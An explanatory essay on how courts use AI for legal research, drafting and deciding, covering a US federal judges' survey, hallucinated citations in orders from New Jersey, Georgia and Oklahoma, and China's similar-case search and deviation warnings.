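# AI in Judicial Decisions: Research Assistance, Drafting and Deciding

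## The three levels of AI involvement and the work of a judge

Courts in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to search case law, summarise files and draft decisions. Most of the newer tools use large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. In October 2025 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, surveyed its contacts in 43 member states, and 33 replied. According to CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), 46% of respondents confirmed that their courts use generative AI, mostly for summaries and other editorial help. About three quarters of that group named off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT. No respondent reported using it to quantify the likely outcome of a case.

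Sources disagree about whether any court lets a machine decide, but the disagreement is largely about wording. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no country in which AI replaces human judges. It notes that Estonia's justice ministry, after misleading news reports, had to state officially that it was not developing a "robot judge" for small claims. Pizarro Zúñiga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary*, finds that several judiciaries already let software displace the judge's discretion in repetitive, simple cases, in rulings made before final judgment, and in decisions on whether a claim is admissible. These findings can both be right, since a judge can remain in office while software takes over some of the work. Asking which tasks the software performs is therefore more informative.

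AI can be involved in judicial decisions at three levels. In research assistance, AI finds, ranks or summarises legal sources or case documents, and a human does the reasoning and writing. In drafting, AI writes all or part of a decision that a judge reviews and signs. In deciding, AI produces the outcome, whether or not a human confirms it.

### The steps of judging

Law students learn to divide a legal problem into issue, rule, application and conclusion. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use this scheme to sort the difficulties that AI meets in adjudication, and they point out that it has no step for facts. This is a large gap in a trial court, where much of the work is establishing what happened. The scheme also stops at the conclusion, before the judge has explained or signed the decision. A fuller list has six steps: finding the law, establishing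 the facts, weighing, choosing an outcome, giving reasons and signing.

A hypothetical small claim shows what each step involves. A tenant leaves a flat after three years, and the landlord returns €300 of her €1,200 deposit. He keeps €600 for a stained carpet and €300 for repainting. She sues for the remaining €900.

The judge first needs the law. Suppose that a landlord may deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear, that he has to prove the damage, and that an appeal court has ruled that he cannot prove a flat's original condition with an inventory the tenant never signed. The judge then needs the facts. The landlord's inventory describes the carpet as "good", but only he signed it, and a message from the tenant's first week, somewhere in the attachments, mentions "the mark by the window". Weighing means applying the rule to this evidence, including the burden of proof, which determines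 who loses if the evidence leaves a point open. The outcome might be €900, €300 or nothing, but as Linna and Linna note, a judge may not leave a matter undecided because it is unclear. The judge then writes down the reasons and signs the decision.

Judges do not follow these steps in order. A judge who comes across the ruling on inventories will go back to the file and look for a signature, so a machine that takes over one step also shapes the steps around it. The list also leaves out work that does not appear in a judgment. Sourdin (2018), in *Judge v Robot?*, stresses that judges manage cases, help parties to settle and explain the law to the public.

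The three levels divide the six steps roughly as follows.

| Step | Research assistance | Drafting | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the law | Machine searches, judge selects | Machine or judge | Machine |
| Establishing the facts | Judge | Machine proposes, judge checks | Machine |
| Weighing | Judge | Machine proposes, judge checks | Machine |
| Choosing an outcome | Judge | Judge, perhaps from a proposal | Machine |
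| Giving reasons | Judge | Machine writes, judge edits | Machine, or nobody |
| Signing | Judge | Judge | Judge, official or nobody |

Drafting and deciding can be hard to separate. If a judge settles on a sum of €900 and has a model write up the decision, the model is plainly drafting. But a draft can also arrive with the outcome filled in. If the judge then goes back to the file and works through the case again, the model has still only drafted. If the judge signs the draft because it seems plausible, the model has decided the case and the judge has confirmed it. The signed judgment can look identical either way, and nobody outside the judge's office may be able to tell which happened.

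A summary of the case file counts as research assistance, since the judge still does the reasoning, but it comes close to drafting. Pizarro Zúñiga observes that summarising means choosing which passages are relevant, and relevance depends on the particular case. A one-page summary of the deposit file that leaves out the message about the mark by the window already partly establishes the facts.

A risk score is a numerical estimate, based on a defendant's record and characteristics, of the chance that they will reoffend or miss court. It does part of the weighing, which research assistance leaves to the judge, but it does not decide the outcome. Risk scores therefore belong between research assistance and deciding, though they are not drafting because they produce no text for the judgment. In the deposit claim, the nearest equivalent would be a figure on the judge's screen showing that landlords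 win 70% of carpet disputes.

### Where such scales come from

Engineers had to classify levels of automation decades before courts did. A much-used early scale, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine that acts on its own. At some levels in between, the machine offers options, acts once a person approves, or acts unless a person objects in time. These arrangements have obvious counterparts in a court office.

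A single line of this kind shows how much the machine does but not what it does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The paper also stresses that automation changes people's work rather than merely reducing it. A judge who used to write judgments and now reviews them is an example.

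Most of judging fits the four functions reasonably well. A search for precedents acquires information, a summary or a risk score analyses it, choosing €900 over €300 selects a decision, and issuing the order carries it out. But the model has no function for giving reasons. A court owes the losing party a written justification that the party can take to a higher court, whereas an operator in a control room has no losing party to answer to. This duty to give reasons is why a scale for courts needs a level for drafting, and why drafting causes so many of the problems.

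Sourdin looks at the justice system as a whole and classifies technology by how much it changes the way courts work. Supportive technology informs and advises the people involved. Replacement technology takes over functions that humans used to perform, as when a video link replaces a hearing in a courtroom. Disruptive technology changes how judges work and can lead to very different forms of justice, for instance when software that predicts outcomes reshapes adjudication. The scale is useful for a court administrator but less helpful for identifying who decides, because a video hearing counts as replacement even though the judge still does all the judging.

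The scales differ most in how they classify drafts. Sourdin mentions a draft or template decision, for a human judge to consider, as one way technology can support judges. Pizarro Zúñiga has only two levels for adjudication, decision support and everything above it. The upper level includes proposed decisions and systems that replace the judge's discretion, but not software that only corrects spelling or simplifies the language. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, prefers three tiers, called AI-Assisted, AI-Led and AI-Automated Judges, because the answer may differ with the responsibility and the type of case. A separate middle level seems better because it leaves open whether a given draft merely helped the judge or settled the case, which depends on how the judge used it.

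### The deposit claim at each level

Suppose first that the judge has only a search tool. She types in "carpet stain deposit deduction" and gets forty rulings, ranked by how closely their wording matches hers. The decisive ruling concerned a scratched kitchen worktop and uses the term "schedule of condition" instead of "inventory", so it ranks thirty-seventh, or it is missing because the database does not cover that court. The judge reads the first ten rulings. All are genuine and concern carpets, and most allow the deduction. She can check all ten in minutes and still get the law wrong. To find out what the list leaves out, she would have to search again by another route, and nothing on the screen suggests that she needs to.

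Many newer tools write an answer instead of returning a list, which introduces the risk of hallucination, false content that a language model presents as fact. A model composes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible name for a case that does not exist. CEPEJ distinguishes output that contradicts the source text from output that adds impossible or false data. In the deposit claim, an answer stating that the tenant signed the inventory would be the first kind of error, and an invented appeal ruling on carpets would be the second. CEPEJ considers hallucinations inevitable with current technology, or at best possible to reduce.

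The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents from a database and the model uses them to answer the question. This makes invention less likely and gives the judge sources to check, but it cannot make up for a bad search. If the search misses the worktop ruling, the answer will accurately describe the wrong cases. Linna and Linna add that the technique does little for evidence, because a library of legal texts cannot establish whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time.

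At the drafting level, the judge uploads the file and receives a six-page draft judgment. It sets out the claim, cites real law and orders the landlord to repay €300, the cost of the repainting. Page three includes the sentence "The carpet was in good condition at the start of the tenancy." This is a finding of fact, although it reads like background. €600 depends on it, and it comes from the landlord's own inventory. The judge can look up the citations in a few minutes, but to test that sentence she has to read the attachments until she reaches the message from the tenant's first week. The draft was meant to save her that reading.

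Two problems make it less likely that she will. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Pizarro Zúñiga links it to heavy workloads and careless review, which can make the promised human oversight impractical. The second is that people must already know the right answer to spot a model's mistake, as Zhang and Xu (2025) argue in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*. This is close to the truth for a missing precedent but somewhat overstated as a general claim, since anyone who opens an unsigned inventory can see that the signature is missing.

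Anchoring is the influence of a first figure, answer or draft on a person's later judgment, and it can affect even a judge who does check. Suppose she finds the tenant's message and begins to doubt the €600 deduction. With the draft in front of her, she may cut the deduction to €400 and feel that she has made a substantial correction. Without the draft, she might have asked whether the landlord had proved any damage at all, and awarded the full €900. How strongly anchoring affects real judges is an empirical question, and Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

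At the level of deciding, the AI system produces the order itself. For example, a tenant and a landlord might fill in an online form, upload their documents and receive an order for €300 a minute later. The order might take effect unless one of them asks for a judge, or there might be a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve it first. That person's options depend on what the system provides with its output. If it provides only a figure, the reviewer must either trust it or redo the whole case.

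Software can also reach an outcome without following anything like the six steps. Sourdin describes a program by Aletras and colleagues that learned textual patterns from decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and predicted results with 79% accuracy on average. If a tenant lost her case on such a prediction, the explanation would be that claims worded like hers usually fail, which would give an appeal court little to review.

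### What reasons and a signature secure

Written reasons mainly serve the losing party. If a judgment bases the landlord's deduction on the inventory, the tenant can argue on appeal that she never signed it. Linna and Linna hold that any legitimate legal system must keep each step towards a decision open to justification and control, so that the public, and the parties through the appeal courts, can examine the result. Writing reasons also makes judges test their own conclusions. A judge inclined to believe the landlord may find, on reaching the paragraph about the carpet, that there is nothing to put in it. When AI supplies a fluent draft, the judge loses that chance to notice the gap.

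Judges have long signed text that other people wrote. In many courts the judge's office, or chambers, includes law clerks and interns who research and draft, and Pizarro Zúñiga concedes that clerks and assistants often do in practice what procedural rules reserve to the judge. Using a language model is partly comparable, but a judge can ask a clerk what she made of the inventory, and the clerk can recall having read it. A language model asked the same question generates more text, which may or may not reflect how the draft was produced.

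A signature ties the decision to one named person who has the power to make it. Without one, that person can be hard to identify. Sourdin takes up the Australian judge Melissa Perry's question of whether the decision-maker in an automated government decision is the programmer, the policymaker, the human official or the computer itself. Legislators sometimes settle this by statute. Under Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act, a computer program's decision counts as the Secretary's own, even though the Secretary has not looked at the case. Sourdin doubts that anyone can say how such a clause would fare in litigation.

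AI drafting tools can also affect judicial independence. No minister may tell a judge how to rule on deposits, but whoever configures a drafting tool could influence thousands of cases without instructing anybody, by having every draft assume that an inventory is accurate. According to the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, regards access to a human judge as essential to judicial independence. CEPEJ adds that AI output must never bind the judge and that courts should use tools under public control. Public control protects against influence by a software company, but less obviously against influence by a government that runs the courts' computers.

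Some of what people value in a judge may not appear in the document. Sourdin quotes the Australian judge Michael Kirby, who in 1999 defended the right to see a judge "struggling conscientiously, in public, with the detail of a case". She contrasts his view with that of Marilyn Warren, then chief justice of Victoria's Supreme Court, who argued that few people attend hearings and that people increasingly get their news from online media. Warren is right about attendance, but the tenant will be at her own hearing, and she is the person who has to accept the result.

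### The case for using AI

The argument for AI in court begins with delay. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes courts facing millions of pending cases with limited resources, and credits AI-assisted tools in Argentina with an increase of nearly 300% in case processing. That figure counts the cases handled, not how many were decided correctly. The potential time savings are still large. Pizarro Zúñiga describes summaries that reduce weeks of reading to seconds. Linna and Linna cite a system for high-volume litigation that cut the time a law firm's associate spent on a response from 16 hours to a few minutes, though they warn that double-checking and correction can use up the time saved. For a tenant with a €900 claim, the realistic alternative to a machine-drafted judgment may be to wait two years for a judgment or never to sue.

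Human judges are also inconsistent. Two tenants with the same carpet and the same unsigned inventory can receive different sums from different judges, and software that treats like cases alike would remove that unfairness. Zhang and Xu accept that language models can achieve high consistency, but consider it a mixed blessing because it can override the particulars of a case. Another concern is that errors become consistent too. When one judge misunderstands the burden of proof, the tenants in her courtroom suffer and an appeal can correct the mistake, but the same mistake in a drafting tool used nationwide would harm every tenant in the same way. The uniform results would also make the mistake look correct.

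The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes Satterthwaite, who reports judges' concern that AI could introduce errors, hallucinations and bias, expose private data, or subvert the right to trial by a human judge. Careful checking could manage much of this risk, but the courts with the longest backlogs, which would gain most from AI, also have the least time to review its output. Pizarro Zúñiga expects congested courts to accept risks that others would refuse.

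Arguments this general can establish little more, so it is more useful to examine particular courts and ask the same four questions about each.

The level of AI involvement depends on what the system produces, whatever the supplier calls the product. A list, a summary, a score, a draft and an order intrude on different steps of a judge's work.

A judge can look up a citation in minutes, but finding a precedent the AI missed or testing a finding of fact can take as long as doing the work without AI.

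CEPEJ wants courts to be open about using generative AI in their decisions. A tenant who does not know that software wrote the sentence about her carpet has less reason to question it.

The judge who signed the decision may have answered for errors, or an appeal court that corrected them, or the state, which CEPEJ would hold liable for the damage. It is also possible that nobody answered for them and the tenant was left €600 short.

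## Legal research tools in American judges' chambers

Federal judges in the United States use AI mainly to look up the law, and most of those who use it do so only occasionally. The best evidence comes from a survey that Northwestern University researchers ran in December 2025 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). They drew a random sample of 502 judges from a list they had compiled of 1,738 active federal judges, and received 112 responses. The sample included about 29% each of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, so that each group was represented in proportion.

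### What the judges reported

Of the 112 judges, 69 had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 25 did so daily or weekly. The AI research features of Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters database of cases and statutes, had the most users (43). ChatGPT came second with 32 users, most of whom said they used it rarely.

The researchers then asked what the judges used AI for, and 110 answered. A judge could tick several uses.

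| Use | Share | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |
| No use of AI in work | 50.9% | 56 |

Two federal judges ticked "make decisions" as a use of AI, but the questionnaire did not define the phrase or ask what they had done, so it is unclear whether they let AI decide anything. The paper's broader "decision making" category includes 12 judges (10.9%), but it also covers preparing questions for a hearing, which leaves the decision entirely with the judge.

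The survey gives two figures for judges who do not use AI. When asked about twelve named tools, 43 of 112 judges (38.4%) answered "never" for every one, but 56 of 110 (51%) selected "I don't use AI in my work" when asked how they use it. Fifteen judges account for the gap because they reported both using a tool and not using AI. Seven of them use a tool rarely, five monthly and three weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the inconsistent answers reflect oversight, infrequent use or both, but infrequent use hardly explains the three weekly users.

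Another cause may be that the researchers did not define "AI", so some judges may not count an AI feature inside Westlaw as AI. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, draws a similar distinction in a letter to the head of the federal courts' Administrative Office. He bans generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers but treats everyday research tools with built-in AI separately. If other judges make the same distinction, 38.4% is the better estimate of those who use no AI at all.

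Staff seem to use AI more than judges do. Of the 108 judges who answered for the clerks and others in their chambers, 43 said their staff use AI for legal research, ten more than said they do so themselves. The true number may be higher, since several judges wrote that they did not know what their staff used. Chambers policies are also a poor guide to actual use, since one of the 22 judges who said they formally prohibit AI lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw.

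The survey received 112 answers from a federal bench of 1,738 judges. In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna calls the random sample a good foundation for extrapolating. Sampling error alone is tolerable for the larger figures, at about nine percentage points either way for a result of 50%, but much worse for the small ones. A result of two judges in 110 is compatible with a true share of about 0.2% to 6% of the federal bench, or between four judges and a little over a hundred.

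The bigger problem is that 390 of the 502 judges did not reply. If none of them uses AI, 14% of the 502 do, and if all of them use it, 91% do. Neither extreme is believable, but random sampling does not narrow the range, because judges chose whether to answer. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who use it may have been less likely to. Bankruptcy judges answered most often (33.7%, against 11.8% of appeal judges) and reported more regular use than district judges, though weighting each group by its real size still gives about 22% for daily or weekly use. The survey is good evidence that using AI for research is common among federal judges and that using it to draft filed documents is much less common, but it is weak evidence for any exact percentage. It does not cover state courts, where most American judges sit.

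### How a research tool arrives at an answer

Suppose a plaintiff filed her claim a day late because the court's filing website was down, and the judge wants to know whether he may accept it. He types the question into a research tool. A tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation usually produces its answer in three steps.

The first step is retrieval. The supplier has already split millions of pages of court opinions into passages and converted each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. The software converts the judge's question the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, often alongside an ordinary keyword search. It then ranks the fetched passages by relevance and keeps perhaps the best ten or twenty. Finally, a language model receives those passages and the question,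 and writes an answer that cites the passages.

Retrieval can miss the controlling case, which the judge is bound to follow. For example, the appeals court above him might have settled the point thirty years ago in a dispute about a snowstorm that closed the clerk's office. That opinion never mentions a website, so the numbers that represent its text may be far from those that represent the question. The software may also have split the opinion between the rule and its exception, and retrieved only the part with the rule.

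A legal research tool can find a relevant case but rank it too low to pass on to the language model. Suppose a judge asks about a website failure, and the binding precedent concerns a snowstorm. If a trial court in another state has ruled on a website failure in nearly the judge's words, that ruling will probably rank first, although it does not bind the judge's court. If the snowstorm case ranks fourteenth and the model receives only ten passages, the binding precedent is left out. Suppliers can give extra weight to higher courts, but the software still has to balance how closely a passage matches the question against how much authority it carries.

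At the writing step, the model can misdescribe a real case. Judges usually set out each side's argument before rejecting one of them, so a passage from the middle of an opinion can look like the court's own view when it is the losing party's. The model may also put quotation marks around its own paraphrase or add an invented case. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

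Invented cases can also reach people who think they are doing ordinary research. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* describes how a lawyer's staff found little support for an argument on Westlaw and Lexis, the rival database from LexisNexis. They turned to web search engines, found what looked like legitimate legal analysis, and copied its citations and some of its wording into a brief. The lack of support in the legal databases was probably more useful, since it suggested that the argument was weak. The same could happen in chambers. One judge in the Northwestern survey wrote that they occasionally search Google and look at the answer from Gemini, Google's AI model, "when it pops up".

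### What a citation check catches

Lawyers and clerks use "citation check" to mean several tasks that take very different amounts of time. The times below are rough guesses for a single citation or question.

| Failure | Cheapest check that reveals it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation | A minute |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Search the opinion for the words | A few minutes |
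| Real case misdescribed | Read the relevant part of the opinion | Ten minutes to an hour |
| Controlling case left out | Research the question again by another route | As long as the original research |

Checking that each cited case exists does not catch every citation error, as a murder appeal in Georgia shows. A trial judge had refused Hannah Payne a new trial in a 33-page order. When the state's Supreme Court heard her appeal in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson said that the order cited at least five cases that do not exist. He counted at least five more citations to cases that did not support the point, including three quotations that do not exist, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026). Looking up every citation would have exposed only the nonexistent cases. Searching for the quoted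 words would have exposed three of the other errors, but finding the rest required reading the cases.

The trial judge may not have used AI. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026), the false citations apparently came from a draft the prosecution supplied. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, told the Supreme Court that somebody had revised her draft, and Peterson replied that the nonexistent cases were already in her first brief. Payne's lawyer said there was "no question" that AI had generated the citations. Leslie had not confirmed this when the court gave prosecutors ten days to explain. A judge who bans AI in chambers can still sign AI-generated text if he adopts a party's draft without checking it.

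Many judges cannot check everything the parties file. One judge, who told Jaitley and colleagues of having between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, thought it unlikely that he or she would spot hallucinated cases and quotations in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. An adversarial system is supposed to rely on opposing lawyers for this, and they also have good reason to produce a controlling case that the other side left out. This check works less well for research inside chambers, because the parties do not see the judge's search or its results, and the case has been decided by the time they read the opinion. American judges are free to ignore what a search returns, whereas Chinese courts require judges to address some results.

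Checking citations does not catch errors about the facts of a case. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, uses an AI tool to turn case filings into a timeline that would take a clerk half an hour to an hour. Another judge in the survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. There was no citation to look up, so finding the mistake meant going back to the transcript.

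### Error rates, old and new

Companies that sell legal research tools argue that their products are safer than general chatbots because the answers draw on a database of real cases. Jaitley and colleagues agree that this makes fake cases less likely, but they think other errors are harder to eliminate, such as a wrong summary of a holding (the point of law a case decided).

The best-known measurement, now out of date, comes from 2024, when Stanford University researchers put legal queries to AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Wu reports that they found mistakes in 17% to 33% of the answers. The tools did better than general-purpose chatbots, but at those rates a judge who asked twenty questions in a week would get about three to seven flawed answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the sound ones. For daily use, the number of mistakes that a quick lookup would reveal matters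 more than the total, but it cannot be worked out from the range alone.

Suppliers have since replaced the language models behind such products, so the 2024 figures may not reflect today's error rates. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters told Wu that their tools had improved significantly and that the tools link to the cases they cite. The improvement is plausible, but both companies sell these tools, and Wu reports no new error rates from them. The links help judges catch invented cases, since a judge can click to see whether a case exists. They help less when the tool misdescribes a real case, because a link makes the description look verified and a busy reader may not open it.

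Los Angeles County Superior Court began a one-year pilot in 2026 of an AI research and drafting tool from the start-up Learned Hand. For now, the court allows it only for certain civil motions. Samantha Jessner, a judge in the pilot, asks it for the controlling California authorities on a subject, the kind of question where an omission does the most damage. A Florida court under Chief Judge Christopher Patterson is testing AI tools on old and active cases, and he calls the preliminary results "very positive".

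Old cases make a better test because the court already knows which authorities mattered and can see what the tool leaves out. But the tool's database must not include the court's own decision, or the tool can copy the answer. One judge in the Northwestern survey reached the opposite conclusion from Patterson. After letting law clerks try CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Thomson Reuters, this judge prohibited AI for case research and decisions because the team thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Neither assessment includes an error count, so other courts can learn little from them.

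### The withdrawn opinion in New Jersey

Judge Julien Neals's letter was about a research failure in his chambers. Shareholders of CorMedix, a company seeking approval for a treatment against catheter infections, had accused its directors and officers of misleading investors. CorMedix asked Neals to dismiss the suit, and on 30 June 2025 his chambers issued an opinion refusing to do so.

Three weeks later Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, sent the court a list of errors but did not ask for a different result. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the errors included misstated case outcomes and fake quotations, some attributed to earlier opinions and some to the defendants. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, after 23 days on the public record.

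In October, after Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about AI, Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. This broke the rules of both the chambers and the law school, although Neals had until then given his own rule only by word of mouth. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review and a citation-checking tool, but somebody docketed this early draft by mistake before any of those checks. Neals calls the docketing human error but does not explain how it happened.

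The missing review explains many of the errors, but perhaps not all of them. A tool that compares quotations with the original text should have flagged the fake ones attributed to earlier opinions. The misstated outcomes concerned real cases, so a lookup would have confirmed only that the cases existed. The quotations attributed to the defendants were claims about the evidence, which a tool for checking case law might not examine. Neals adds that the supplier has built AI into the checking tool too, and that his clerks have instructions to verify its output. That is sensible, though it means clerks must spend time checking a tool meant to save them time.

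The false quotations from the defendants also don't fit the description of the intern's work as legal research, since researching case law doesn't require quotations from the parties. The intern may have asked ChatGPT for more than cases or pasted in passages that it added unprompted, or those errors may have had another source. Bloomberg Law's *Judges called out for nonfactual rulings admit to use of AI* places the incident in the drafting process, beside that of Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, whose clerk used an AI tool as a drafting assistant. Research turns into drafting much more easily with a chatbot than with a database, because a chatbot answers in paragraphs, while a database returns a list of cases that someone has to read before writing anything from it.

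For almost four months, the parties had no official account of ChatGPT's part in the opinion. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that Lichtman's letter had not mentioned AI. In late August Neals issued a corrected opinion, with a footnote stating only that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft. He also removed the first version from public view so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would rely on it. That worry was reasonable, but a clear withdrawal notice on the document would have addressed it. Because the original is gone from the docket, outsiders cannot easily compare the two versions to see how much of the reasoning rested on false quotations.

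In the corrected opinion, the judge again refused to dismiss the suit. This could be because the errors were harmless or because the judge was anchored to the refusal already published, and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which.

Neals answered publicly for the error, took what he calls appropriate action over the intern, and put his ban in writing. Other judges thought the ban was a mistake. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who trains colleagues on AI, argues that judges should embrace the technology. She notes that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with AI and may assume that it is allowed. A written ban corrects that misunderstanding but does less to prevent concealment, and this intern had already broken two policies without telling anyone. Rodriguez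 instead has his staff clear each new tool with him and check all AI-generated content on Westlaw or Lexis. His approach seems more likely to catch the next mistake, because staff who may use AI openly have less reason to hide it, and a judge who knows which passages came from a chatbot knows which ones to check. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 is similarly permissive, allowing judges and their staff to use AI tools and experiment with them.

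### Two invented cases in Oklahoma

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm newsletter, reports that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator from the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation that he had himself used ChatGPT for research. An order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist.

The Oklahoma judge knew that he was relying on a chatbot. No intern had concealed anything, and no unfinished draft had been released by mistake. Better research software might have prevented the error, but it was also the easiest kind to detect, since looking up the two cases would have exposed them in a few minutes. The consequences look heavier than in New Jersey, at least in form. Neals wrote a letter of explanation to court administrators for a senator to read, while the Oklahoma judge had to answer a state investigator's questions in what Dechert describes as a misconduct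 investigation.

Oklahoma's courts have been stricter with lawyers as well. In February 2026 the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, responded to AI-invented citations with its *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026). The order cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about lawyers who had submitted nonexistent opinions with fake quotations. A false citation is at least as serious in a judge's order. An opposing lawyer and a judge both read a lawyer's brief before it can affect anyone, but a judge's order takes effect before that kind of review, and the person most likely to check its citations is the losing side's lawyer. CorMedix had a partner at a large law firm to do that, but many people who lose in a state court have no lawyer.

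## Similar-case search and draft judgments in China's courts

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, requires judges to search for earlier cases in some disputes and to account for what they find. Many judges already searched out of habit before the requirement. *Supreme People's Court to require prior case search* (2017), a post on the Chinese judiciary blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, describes the policy that made searching compulsory from May 2017. The court issued fuller guidance, for trial use, in July 2020.

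### The duty to search

The 2020 guidance defines a similar case as one that a court has already decided with legal effect and that resembles the pending case in its basic facts, disputed points and legal issues. Most routine cases don't require a search for similar cases. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), the judge in charge must search when the legal principles are unclear or conflict, or when the court's president or a division head orders it. The judge must also search when somebody proposes sending the case to a meeting of specialist judges or to the adjudication committee, a group of senior judges that discusses difficult cases.

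The guidance also fixes the order in which judges consult sources.

| Order | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding cases that the Supreme People's Court has selected | The judge should refer to them, unless newer law conflicts |
| 2 | The Supreme People's Court's model cases and its own rulings | For consideration |
| 3 | Reference cases and rulings of the provincial high court | For consideration |
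| 4 | Rulings of the next court up | For consideration |

The law firm Han Kun describes only the guiding cases as binding in practice. Among other cases, judges give priority to those from the past three years. A judge who finds a similar case in one tier need not search the tiers below it.

Because of this order, the way search software measures similarity can change who wins. Suppose a claim like the tenant's, over a carpet and an unsigned inventory, came before a Chinese district court. Suppose also that last year the provincial high court let a shop's landlord keep a deposit based on an inventory that only he had signed, while the intermediate court directly above the judge has ruled for a dozen tenants of flats. If the software treats the shop case as similar, the judge finds it in the third tier and may stop there without seeing the dozen rulings for tenants. If the software treats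 it as different, she moves on to the fourth tier and finds them.

None of these rulings binds the judge. Following the top result takes little explanation, but if she departs from it, she may have to justify her decision to the colleagues who asked for the search. She has to record which platform she used, how she searched and what she did with the results, either in a separate report in the case file or in the internal trial report, which the parties cannot see.

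The parties can test the search only by citing cases themselves. If a party or prosecutor cites a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it relied on that case and why. It can answer other cited cases orally. The blog predicts that judges will prefer to answer orally because they are held responsible for their decisions and want to reduce their own risk. The losing tenant might therefore get no written response about the ruling that mattered most.

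A later post on Supreme People's Court Monitor suggests that the main motive for compulsory searches is consistency within the court administration, more than respect for precedent. China Justice Observer's *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System* lists restricting judges' discretion as one of the aims. The constraint on judges is therefore intentional, and better software makes it easier to enforce.

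### The 2022 opinions on AI

China's Supreme People's Court issued its opinions on judicial AI in December 2022 (最高人民法院, 2022). Under these opinions, AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. Its output may serve only as a reference, and judges must make all decisions and remain responsible for them. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

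The rule is firm about who decides, but it allows AI output to serve as a reference both in deciding cases and in supervising judges' work. A judge can close the drafting tool, but nothing in the opinions lets her opt out when a division head, who also counts as a user, examines her rulings with AI.

The opinions also call for transparency, mostly towards the bodies that review, evaluate and register the systems, but they do not require courts to tell the parties that AI helped to prepare a judgment. This is a good example of what Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, that terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" hide fundamental differences between Chinese and common law courts. Lawyers can face a stricter standard. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reports that a 2025 ruling by the Xiamen Maritime Court required lawyers to fully disclose their use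 of AI.

### How deviation warnings work

In the same opinions, the court encourages management tools that include deviation warnings, which flag rulings that depart from the usual pattern. The opinions list these warnings alongside tools for preventing judicial corruption, but specify no formula, threshold or consequence for the judge.

In a hypothetical theft case, such a tool could first extract the factors that usually determine a sentence, such as the value stolen, earlier convictions and whether the thief confessed. It would then find past cases with similar factors and calculate their average sentence and standard deviation, a common measure of how widely the sentences vary. Suppose the average is 20 months and the standard deviation is 3 months. If the court sets the alarm at two standard deviations, any draft sentence below 14 months or above 26 months triggers a warning.

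A judge may have a good reason for a lenient sentence. The thief may have stolen medicine for his child, for example, but the software has no field for motive. The calculation therefore treats her leniency the same way as leniency bought with a bribe.

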